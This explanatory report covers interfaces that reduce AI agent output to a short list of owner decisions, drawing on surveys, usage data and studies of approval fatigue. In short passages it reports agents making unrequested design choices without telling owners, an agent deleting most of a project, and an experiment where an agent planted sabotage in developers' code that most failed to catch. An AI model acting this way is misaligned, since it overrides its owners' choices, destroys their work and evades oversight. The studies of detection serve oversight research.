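# Interfaces that reduce large volumes of AI agent output to a few decisions for the owner

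## Why owners cannot read everything their agents produce

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks in many steps with little direction, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. Its owner is the person who started the work, has authority over it and is responsible for the result. Agents now write code, draft documents, analyse data and operate other software, and one owner can run several at once but has no more time to read than before. Designers have therefore begun to build interfaces that sort the output and show owners only the decisions they need to make.

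In August 2026, the owner of several websites had an agent check them for broken links. The owner recounts in *The Decision Packet* (2026) that the agent found several dozen and fixed most of them, the obvious ones, by itself. Fourteen links needed a judgment, such as whether to redirect an old address or retire it, or whether to restore a missing image or remove the reference. The agent asked about these in chat, one at a time, and stopped work after each question until the owner answered.

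The owner said every question was legitimate, and fourteen short questions are not much to read. The effort went into recovering the context each time: which page the question was about, what the alternatives were, and how the choice fitted the rest of the work. The owner later gathered such choices into a decision packet, a single page that holds them all. This is one person's account and includes no timings, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. The agent also made most of its repairs without asking anyone.

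### What comes back from an agent

The best public record of ordinary agent work comes from programming. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, over roughly eight months. Both agents work in a loop. The model reads the owner's request and calls a tool, for example to run a test, then reads the result and calls another tool, until it returns a final answer. On average, one request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, and took 4.3 minutes. The median request needed two tool calls, but one in a hundred needed 113 or more.

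The record of all these steps is called the trace. In both products it contains the user's messages, the text the agent displayed, every tool call with its exact arguments, and every result, all with time stamps. It also contains the model's reasoning, but in encrypted form, so the owner cannot read that part.

Owners receive a daily mixture of drafts, code changes, findings, logs, questions, and requests for permission to act. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. About 56% of them went on writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, 17% on operating software, 14% on planning or exploring, and 13% on data analysis or prose. The share for data analysis or prose roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026. Not all owners are programmers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026),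 the company's average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex.

Running more agents also makes it harder for owners to keep up. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers in their own organisation, Microsoft Research, who regularly run coding sessions side by side. Running three at once was most common. The participants missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was working on what. At the high end, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours to a day. That figure covers running time and does not directly measure how much text anyone had to read, and it comes from a company with unusually easy access to its own agents. Still, an owner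 at that ratio is responsible for more hours of agent work than they have working hours to check it.

### Output speed and reading speed

Long and colleagues quote several figures for the gap between how much agents produce and how much owners read, but two of them differ from the figures in the original sources.

The sounder comparison sets output of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second against a reading speed of about 5.3. (A token is the unit in which language models process text, about three-quarters of an English word.) The output figures are from TraceLab, and they are the median speeds for Codex and Claude respectively. The reading figure goes back to Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, who combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and arrived at 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. The conversion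 is then

238 words per minute ÷ 60 ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 5.3 tokens per second,

which makes the agents roughly six to nine times faster than their readers.

That ratio is a rough comparison. Zhu and colleagues timed the models only while they were generating, and counted hidden reasoning and text sent to tools as well as the words a user would see. Brysbaert's figure is for reading prose, and someone checking a code change against the rest of a program probably reads more slowly.

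Comparing writing and reading speeds doesn't measure an owner's workload, because an agent that writes quickly for a minute and then waits an hour adds little to read. The TraceLab totals give a rough estimate of that workload. The 43 developers' agents produced about 187 million output tokens, or roughly 140 million words if all of it were prose. At 238 words a minute, reading it would take about 9,800 hours, or nearly 230 hours per developer, which is close to six working weeks out of eight months. That would be possible, and about 40% of the Codex portion was reasoning that nobody could have read. But the estimate leaves out everything the agents read, which an owner would often need in order to judge the result. It also spreads the load evenly over 43 people, although a few very long sessions dominate the data. Owners therefore generally cannot read everything without displacing other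 work. For the heaviest users, reading everything is impossible. OpenAI reports that by June 2026 its top 1% of daily Codex users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

Long and colleagues also write that a single user task generates about 12 actions and 3,200 words. In Anthropic's original, those numbers describe one prompt in a session where the user showed expert knowledge of the task. The average prompt produced around 10 actions and 2,400 words, and a novice's prompt about 5 actions and 600 words. At Brysbaert's rate, the output takes ten minutes to read for an average prompt, more than thirteen for an expert's, and two and a half for a novice's. The typical reading load is therefore smaller than Long and colleagues imply, but it is largest for the owners best able to judge the work.

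Long and colleagues misreport the remaining figure. They write that agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute while focused humans read 20 to 40, and that generation runs five to seven times faster than reading. In their source, a blog post by a developer, Crosley (2026), *Your Agent Writes Faster Than You Can Read*, the 20 to 40 lines are what a human *writes* in a minute. Crosley estimated that range from a personal record of past code changes and calls the numbers illustrative. Dividing the two ranges gives five to seven, but this ratio compares two writing speeds and isn't evidence about reading.

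### What developers report

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides evidence on whether people feel the gap in practice, which speeds cannot show. The team recruited participants during five weeks of August and September 2026 through social media and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. They received 583 submissions and excluded nearly two-thirds: 122 were incomplete, duplicate or otherwise unusable, 251 were completed in less than 13 minutes although the questionnaire was designed to take 20 to 30, and seven failed a manual review.

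Of the 202 people who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that a person checking every line cannot keep up with the code agents write. About 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble finding problems in code that looked plausible. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not a challenge.

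An agent may delete data or read a file of passwords while it works, and the finished code will show no sign of it. Many agents ask permission before steps like these. Wu and colleagues also asked developers about these approvals, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way, with 70% often doing so, compared with 43% of those who reported none. One possible explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests, but Wu and colleagues did not count requests and so cannot test it.

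About 65% of respondents wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they reported giving agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing or planning, explained only 2.1%. An interface that interrupts everyone equally often would presumably suit few developers.

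These results are self-reported. Nobody watched the developers review agent output or counted the errors they let through, so the 69% is evidence only that developers believe they cannot keep up. The respondents were volunteers who currently use agents, 64% of them in the United States, and they may be keener on the technology than developers in general. The strict screening may have removed honest answers given quickly and kept some dishonest ones given slowly, though the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment channels. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible.

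### Reading everything, nothing or a selection

Reading everything an agent produces is right for a small or dangerous job, but as a general policy it means that work waits for the owner instead of the agent. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells automated code review, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton provide better evidence, drawn from records of what developers did. Their data cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports their finding that agents significantly raise the amount of code developers produce but not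 the amount of software their companies ship.

Agents can also produce more than any plausible staff could read. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) reports that code changes merged per day at Anthropic rose from roughly 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

The opposite policy is to read nothing and trust the tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research, which found that many AI-written pull requests (bundles of changes that programmers submit for review) receive no review. Crosley describes how this policy can go wrong. An agent reworked 47 files in nine minutes, every automated check passed, and Crosley merged the change without reading all of it. Three days later a teammate asked why the payment service now retried failed requests at fixed intervals instead of waiting longer after each failure, as it had before. The new code was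 technically correct, so it passed the tests, but nobody had chosen the new behaviour and Crosley hadn't known about it.

Users who turn on automatic approval may still be supervising the agent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarising Anthropic's usage data, reports that new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by the 750th session. Wu and colleagues note from the same research that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, possibly because they now watch it work instead of answering prompts.

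Most careful owners therefore seem to end up reading only a selection. The software developer Simon Willison reports that the team behind Claude Code still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers. Crosley's remedy is to read the three most-changed files in full after every session. This takes little enough effort that people might do it. It might have missed the payment change, though, because that line was in the thirty-first file, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the owner would have wanted a say in it.

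The first problem is therefore deciding what to select, and on what grounds. The second is presenting the selection, since even fourteen sound questions can waste a person's afternoon if they arrive one by one and without context. The hardest is knowing whether the selection worked. The owner of the websites could judge each of the fourteen questions, but couldn't tell from them whether the agent should also have asked about one of the repairs it made without reporting them.

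## What counts as an owner decision

An owner decision is a choice that the agent should not settle alone. A choice counts as one when it meets three conditions:

1. More than one option is live, so that a sensible owner who knew the facts might take any of them.
2. The options differ in a way the owner cares about, or would care about if someone pointed it out.
3. The agent lacks the authority or the knowledge to choose.

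Most of the broken links that the agent repaired without asking presumably had only one sensible fix. Choosing whether to redirect an old address or retire it is different because both options work but send visitors to different places, and the owner may be the only one who knows whether the old page still matters.

Dropping any of the conditions lets the wrong items onto the list. If an item needs only one live option, owners spend their time confirming foregone conclusions, and the record counts each confirmation as a decision. If the difference between options needn't matter to the owner, the list includes trivia. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a function that looks for two numbers adding up to a target. When no such pair exists, the function can return an empty list or raise an error. The choice changes how other programs behave, but few owners would want a message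 about it. If items qualify even when the agent has everything it needs to decide, every hard choice goes back to the owner, including the ones the owner delegated because the agent is good at them.

An agent may need permission, for example to delete a file permanently, or it may need a fact, for example when it finds two files with the same name. These needs call for different answers. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguished between them in testing ten language models on 156 short scenarios. In one part of the study, the models worked with simulated tools, and every question they asked received a plain yes. Of the 120 questions that a yes fully answered, 117 led to the action. The other 107 needed more than a yes because they proposed a different action, asked when to act, or asked for a fact as well as permission. When the models asked about timing, they went ahead in only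 a third of cases. An interface with only an approve button could have fully answered just over half of these questions.

People also disagree about which decisions belong to the owner. Three computer science students independently labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios by whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a fact or refuse, and all three agreed on only 79. The panel was small and unusual, but the result suggests that no definition will sort every case the same way for every owner.

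### Items that resemble owner decisions

Agents send owners several other kinds of message, and interfaces often put them all in one list. The examples below are invented, and all involve repairing a website.

| Item | Example | How it differs from an owner decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | May the agent run this command? | It concerns one step, and the owner can allow the step without choosing the outcome |
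| Notification | The link check has finished | It needs no answer |
| Clarifying question | Which of two sites did the owner mean? | The owner supplies a fact and has nothing to weigh |
| Assumption already acted on | The agent redirected an old page without asking | It may have been an owner decision, but the agent has taken it |
| Quality check | Does the repaired page display properly? | It has a right answer, which a competent tester could find |
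| Task only the owner can do | Signing in to renew a domain name | The choice is over and the work remains |

Permission prompts are the easiest to mistake for owner decisions, because both end in a yes or a no. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. They were judging whether the agent was doing what they wanted, but a prompt usually lets them only approve or refuse a command. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing what an agent may do from what the user intended, and refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If an owner blocks a command to delete a folder, for example, the agent may still empty the folder some other way.

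Choosing an outcome does not authorise every step towards it. The software behind *The Decision Packet* records the owner's choices but grants no permission to publish, deploy or delete anything. The same owner later added an "action sheet" for jobs that only a person can do, such as making a phone call. It is a separate page because these jobs stay open until someone has done them and confirmed it, whereas a decision closes when the owner makes it.

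### Notify, question and review

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, uses a shorter list. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) divides an agent's messages into three kinds, using an email assistant as an example. The assistant *notifies* Chase of something important that it can't act on, such as a contract to sign. It *questions* Chase when it lacks information, such as whether Chase wants to go to a conference. It asks for *review* when it has drafted something sensitive, such as an outgoing email, which Chase can approve, edit or send back with comments.

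This scheme works well for building an inbox, because each kind of message needs different controls, but it is too coarse for choosing what deserves an owner's attention. The contract counts as a notification, although Chase has to decide whether to sign it. The conference counts as a question, but so would a request for a missing phone number, which involves no judgment. A review of a draft email might be a check of its tone or a decision about a promise it makes to a customer. The scheme also leaves out choices the agent has already made without stopping to send a message.

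LangChain has since refined the answers an owner can give more than the reasons for asking. *Human in the loop*, LangChain's current documentation, lists approve, edit, reject and respond. "Respond" is only for answering a question from the agent. If an owner uses it to refuse an action, the software passes the refusal to the model as a successful result. The difference between a question and a request for permission therefore affects how the code behaves.

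Paperclip's *Decisions*, the documentation for a product that manages teams of agents, describes eleven kinds of item that can need a person's attention, including failed runs and budget alerts. It reserves the word "decision" for cases where an agent knows what should happen next but isn't allowed to do it. This definition covers missing authority clearly, but it fits less well when the agent doesn't know what the owner would prefer. The agent must offer one to eight options and attach the exact changes each would make, though a request with only one option is closer to a permission prompt.

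### Risk, ambiguity and reversibility

Companies have to decide in advance which kinds of decisions to leave to people and which to give to agents. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, proposes sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open, and risk is the harm a wrong answer would do. The briefing draws on about thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and takes its examples from One NZ, a telecommunications company with more than fifty agents.

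When ambiguity and risk are both low, the decision is routine and the company can automate it, as One NZ does when agents pick groups of customers for a marketing campaign. People lead when both are high. For example, an agent at One NZ recommends how to manage power across the network, but people decide because the choice trades reliability against cost. Coming up with ideas for a marketing campaign is ambiguous but low in risk, so agents can produce many ideas and staff choose among them.

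The remaining combination, high risk with little ambiguity, is the most useful for designing a short list. One NZ lets agents upgrade customers' plans, although mistakes there are expensive. Its leaders made the owner decision once, by setting rules such as never getting a customer's price wrong, and people now handle the exceptions. High stakes alone are therefore a poor reason to ask the owner about every case. Agents can follow written rules well. Three models that Pochampally tested with explicit policies averaged 97% or better on when to act and when to ask.

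Owners may be reluctant to write rules that settle decisions in advance, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They chose "ask" for most of their rules, so they had to make those decisions while the agent was working, and they then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests.

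The MIT CISR matrix is built from executives' accounts, and the briefing does not compare companies that use it with companies that don't. The matrix also counts reversibility as part of risk, but interface designers would do better to separate the two. Risk helps determine whether the owner should have a say, while reversibility determines whether the owner's input can wait until the agent has acted. For example, taking down the wrong page of a busy website does real harm, but the owner may be able to restore it in a minute. Sending a slightly wrong email to one customer does little harm but is irreversible.

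Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent, which can add an item to a cart freely but may need approval for an order that would be expensive to return. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions by whether the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, can only compensate for the change, would find recovery difficult, or cannot reverse the action at all. It warns that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The agent also needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a tested way of doing so. The action must have had no irreversible effects elsewhere, and restoring the earlier state must not destroy later work, such as edits made to a page since the saved copy.

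### Assumptions: decisions taken without asking

When an owner's instructions leave something open, an agent can ask about it, state an assumption and continue, or continue as if nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories to classify how research agents respond to vague requests. An owner can correct a stated assumption, but has to find an unstated one in the finished work.

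Wu defines a hidden assumption in AI-written code by three properties: the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but produced meaningfully different code. Wu's main example is a request for a login system that "checks credentials and returns a session token". A typical result contains at least five assumptions. For example, it scrambles stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break, and keeps the list of logged-in users in temporary memory. The code would run and could pass its tests.

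Wu collected 180 programming tasks with 676 such assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The requests were ambiguous by design, so ordinary ones may contain fewer. But the tasks were small, and an agent that asked about every assumption in a day's work would overwhelm its owner with questions. Most of the assumptions would also fail the condition that the owner care about the difference. The few that matter are hard to pick out by how often they occur. One weak password method can undermine a whole system, but only 3% of the tasks contained a security assumption.

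An agent's failure to ask about a choice doesn't show that the choice was minor. All ten models Pochampally tested asked less often when they had to do a task than when they judged a proposed action in the same scenario. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show what caused the drop. *AM-Bench* (2026) also found few requests for clarification when users hadn't made the limits of a task clear. Whether an agent asks can also depend on the software it runs in. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), one model asked in 31.8% of runs under one coding tool and 10.5% under another, where it tended instead to stop after a silent trial run.

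One response is to let the agent proceed and list its assumptions afterwards. Planetz's *Decisions*, the documentation for a product that supervises AI-built software, describes a queue of choices that agents made without asking. Each choice has a card showing the task it came from, how far it reaches, how reversible it is, and which of the owner's requirements it satisfies or departs from. An "unanchored" badge marks a choice tied to no requirement or design. The owner can filter the queue to show only "expensive" choices, which are hard to undo. The owner can approve a choice, reject it, turn it into a formal requirement, or send it for correction. Approving or rejecting locks the verdict so a later run can't silently reverse it.

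The two marks are well chosen. "Unanchored" marks choices on which the owner never gave an instruction, and "expensive" marks those where delay will do harm. But on a project with few written requirements, nearly everything will be unanchored. The agent should also have raised an "expensive" choice before making it, and other work may depend on that choice by the time it reaches the queue. The lock saves the owner from answering the same question twice, but it also makes a hasty approval permanent.

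Planetz also argues that owners needn't be able to write the code, because they only have to recognise whether the outcome is what they asked for. That seems right for a choice about how a page looks, but wrong for the password method, which an owner without security training could easily approve. A queue can also only list the assumptions that software finds. Wu's best open-source setup scored 0.66 when it had to name the same design decision as the reference list, where 1 means finding every assumption and reporting no false ones. Planetz's page is a vendor's description of an early version and offers no evidence that owners catch more mistakes with the queue.

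In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that showed an agent's assumptions alongside the task's requirements. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. The study leaves open how important an assumption must be before the agent should interrupt.

### Hard cases

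A feature flag is a switch in a program that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Programmers remove flags once a feature is permanent, and an agent can find candidates for removal by age. *The Decision Packet* includes a constructed example in which a flag that looks stale is an emergency switch for turning off payments. An agent that knows only the flag's age will see removal as the only sensible option. The owner sees at least three options: keep the flag and name someone responsible for it, keep it and schedule a drill, or remove it.

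Sing (2019), in *How to Manage Outdated Feature Flags*, reports that the software company Optimizely found 11 flags that looked ready for removal, but the people responsible for the features kept two of them, including an emergency switch. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System*, describe agents that remove old flags at the delivery company DoorDash. An engineer confirms the value each flag should leave behind before any code changes. DoorDash plans to skip that step for low-risk cases, such as an on-off flag that is on for everyone and on by default.

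A healthy emergency switch can look exactly like that. Datadog's *Kill switches*, another vendor's guide, recommends leaving the feature on by default and marking the switch as permanent so that software doesn't list it as stale. DoorDash keeps an exclusion list that could do the same job. The agent doesn't know the flag's purpose, so the flag is an owner decision the first time. Once someone has recorded the purpose, it needn't come up again.

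**Choices that cause problems together.** In Wu's login example, the agent issues plain session tokens that are useless without a stored list of users, and it keeps that list in one program's memory. Either choice might be fine alone, but together they tie the system to a single running program and log everyone out when it restarts. Checking each choice separately would miss this, so it is better to apply the three conditions to them as a group and ask the owner before the next step makes them hard to change.

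The definition includes differences owners *would* care about because they can't state a preference about something they haven't thought of. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested a coding assistant that questions programmers about their designs. One participant said that without the questions they would have missed at least five of their decisions. Participants using Aporia made about three times as many decisions as those using Claude Code. This suggests that owners' silence about a choice is weak evidence of indifference. However, more decisions are not necessarily better ones, and an owner who wants a short list may not welcome three times as many.

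**A decision that belongs to someone else.** An agent may need a decision that its owner has no right to make. In *The Decision Packet*'s flag example, the person reviewing the list holds back one stalled experiment to discuss with its former owner's manager, so the reviewer's task becomes finding the right person to decide. Software can route some of these cases. DoorDash sends each removal ticket to whoever created the flag, though that person may have moved on. LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* describes shared agents whose actions only people with editing rights can review. Someone who can edit an agent may not have authority over the customers or money its actions affect, so an inbox with correct access settings can still show a decision to the wrong person. Paperclip blocks one way around limits on authority by refusing any option whose effects exceed the proposing agent's own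 authority.

### Stating the owner's role

Even a well-chosen item goes wrong if the owner misunderstands what the task is. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran design workshops with 12 people, in four groups of three, who had marked student work in computer science or psychology. An AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee its grading, about 15 seconds per answer, and the researchers told them to look for possible errors and think about how they would approach the job in future.

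Most of them started grading each answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. All four groups later said this had been inefficient and that the task left their responsibilities unclear. One psychologist knew the job was oversight but fell back into old grading habits because the answers were laid out like an exam.

The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two deliberately left out accept and reject buttons for individual answers and had a single button to finish the task. One of those two also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four added ways to sort or group the answers so that a person could focus on the important ones. Nobody tested these designs, and the workshops did not measure whether any approach caught more mistakes. They show that people can easily end up doing the wrong job, but with 12 participants, all new to overseeing AI grading, they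 can't establish how often this happens.

The same mistake is likely wherever an interface puts approve and reject buttons beside an agent's work. An owner who sees those buttons next to a repaired page will probably inspect the repair. If the real choice is whether the old page should exist at all, the interface has to state that choice, name the person who should make it, and show who has already checked the repair.

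## Cognitive load and the case for a short list

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, the small amount of information someone can keep in mind and use at once. Pressing an approve button takes almost no effort, but deciding whether to press it may take a lot. For example, an owner deciding whether to redirect an old web address has to keep the page, the alternatives and the purpose of the site in mind at the same time.

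Agents can reduce an owner's workload and still leave demanding supervision work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks took. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand. Respondents most often gave these ratings to reviewing code that wasn't their own (59%), keeping track of changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was right or finished (57%).

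### Four costs of each item

**Reading** is the time it takes to get through the item itself. Removing items or shortening them reduces it.

**Recovering context** means working out what an item is about and how it fits the rest of the work. This was the main burden of the fourteen broken links, since each question was short. Long and colleagues interviewed a developer who would return to a session and be unable to remember, or even find, what they had told the agent to do. Before the researchers' later experiment, 15 of the 16 participants said they had difficulty reconstructing agents' decisions. Shortening an item can make recovering context harder if the owner then has to look up what the summary left out.

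**Switching** is the effort of leaving one task for another and then returning. Even when an item is perfectly clear, owners still have to pick up the work they were doing before. Fourteen of the 16 participants found switching between agent sessions mentally taxing.

**Staying alert** is hard over a long series in which nearly every item is harmless. Attention declines even when the items are short, clear and part of one task, which keeps the other mental demands low. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the permission questions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

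A short list mainly reduces how much the owner has to read and makes it easier to stay alert. It does little to reduce the work of understanding the context behind each decision, because three unexplained questions can take longer to answer than ten clear ones. It reduces task switching only if the items arrive together.

### Measuring workload with NASA-TLX

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. NASA credits Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center with developing it in the 1980s as a paper questionnaire. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of robotic help with medication for people with dementia, gives typical wordings, such as "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?"

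In the original version, people also say which scales mattered most. Six scales make fifteen pairs, and people choose from each pair the scale that had more to do with the workload. Participants in *Relationship between the level of mental fatigue induced by a prolonged cognitive task and the degree of balance disturbance* (2026) did this after a 90-minute attention test. The number of times a person chooses a scale, from zero to five, is its weight. If *r* is a rating from 0 to 100 and *w* is its weight, then

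overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) ÷ 15.

For example, suppose an owner spends an hour reviewing an agent's work and gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 55 | 2 | 110 |

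The total is 1,000, so the weighted score is about 67. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), researchers now commonly skip the weights, because collecting them takes time and the benefit is unclear. The plain average, called Raw TLX, is 50 in this example. It is lower partly because it gives physical demand, which hardly matters when someone is reading a screen, the same weight as mental demand.

Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them the same way. The performance scale can also cause errors. If people are asked how successful they were, a high answer means less load, so researchers have to reverse it before averaging. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, rates the index at 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing such measures.

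For a list of owner decisions, the separate scales are more useful than the total. For example, high temporal demand suggests that items are arriving too fast, while high frustration may mean that owners can't find what they need. But reading an item and recovering its context both count as mental demand, so to distinguish them a researcher has to time them or ask about them separately. People also fill in the questionnaire after the task, so it doesn't show when their attention began to fall.

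### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

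143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which now replaces most prompts by default, blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that a tester caught.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures come from different people at different points. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose those points at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

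Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. About five in six testers let the command through early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Sending owners fewer prompts of the same kind might therefore bring the success rate back to only 17%. The prompts themselves, or what people expect from them, must also be part of the problem.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers were also not in their own codebases and had little to lose if a command destroyed the files, so owners might look harder at a threat to their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

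Research outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put in their code. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. If users should refuse only one prompt in a hundred, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

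Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Plans may also be wrong more often than individual commands, and the figures don't show how many rejections were justified. Still, users object quite often when they have a choice of approach to consider, which is closer to an owner decision than permission to run one command.

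According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An interface that asks too often can therefore lead owners to turn off its requests entirely.

### Approvals in reports of file damage

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026) studied how agents misuse their access to files. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent act without asking.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent products. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

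Inadequate user review was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. One person turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 31 reports, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

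Showing fewer prompts might persuade people to leave approvals switched on, but it wouldn't help someone who reads a request carefully and still can't tell what the command will do. That person needs to see the command's effects, such as which files it would change or delete.

These reports can't show how often approvals fail, because people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong. Automatic approval may appear often partly because so many people use it. The causes also overlap. Zhong and colleagues found fault with the software that runs the agents in 218 reports and with the model in 168, so it would be wrong to put most of the blame on inattentive users. An agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

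### Batching, interruption and delay

An interface can interrupt the owner whenever a question comes up, or it can hold questions and present them as a batch. The saving is easy to estimate. Suppose an owner has *n* decisions that each take *d* minutes to judge, and that each visit costs another *s* minutes to leave other work, recover the context and return afterwards. The total time is

- n × (s + d) if the questions arrive separately
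- s + n × d if they arrive together.

Batching therefore saves (n − 1) × s minutes. If each visit added two minutes, the owner with fourteen broken links would save 26 minutes. The estimate assumes that the decisions share a context, as links on related sites mostly do. If the fourteen decisions were about unrelated projects, the owner would still have to recover the context fourteen times, even on a single page.

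Batching questions delays the answers. If questions arise evenly over two hours and the owner sees them at the end, the average question waits an hour. Meanwhile the agent has to stop, find other work or guess. Guessing is risky because people most often step in to correct an agent's direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. The longer an agent continues after such a mistake, the more work it may have to redo.

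Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues whose 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work partway through a task to confirming it all at the end. That preference is a reason not to save everything for one final page, though it doesn't show which arrangement leads to better decisions.

Batching agent output by finished pieces of work makes more sense than batching it at set times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions as a group.

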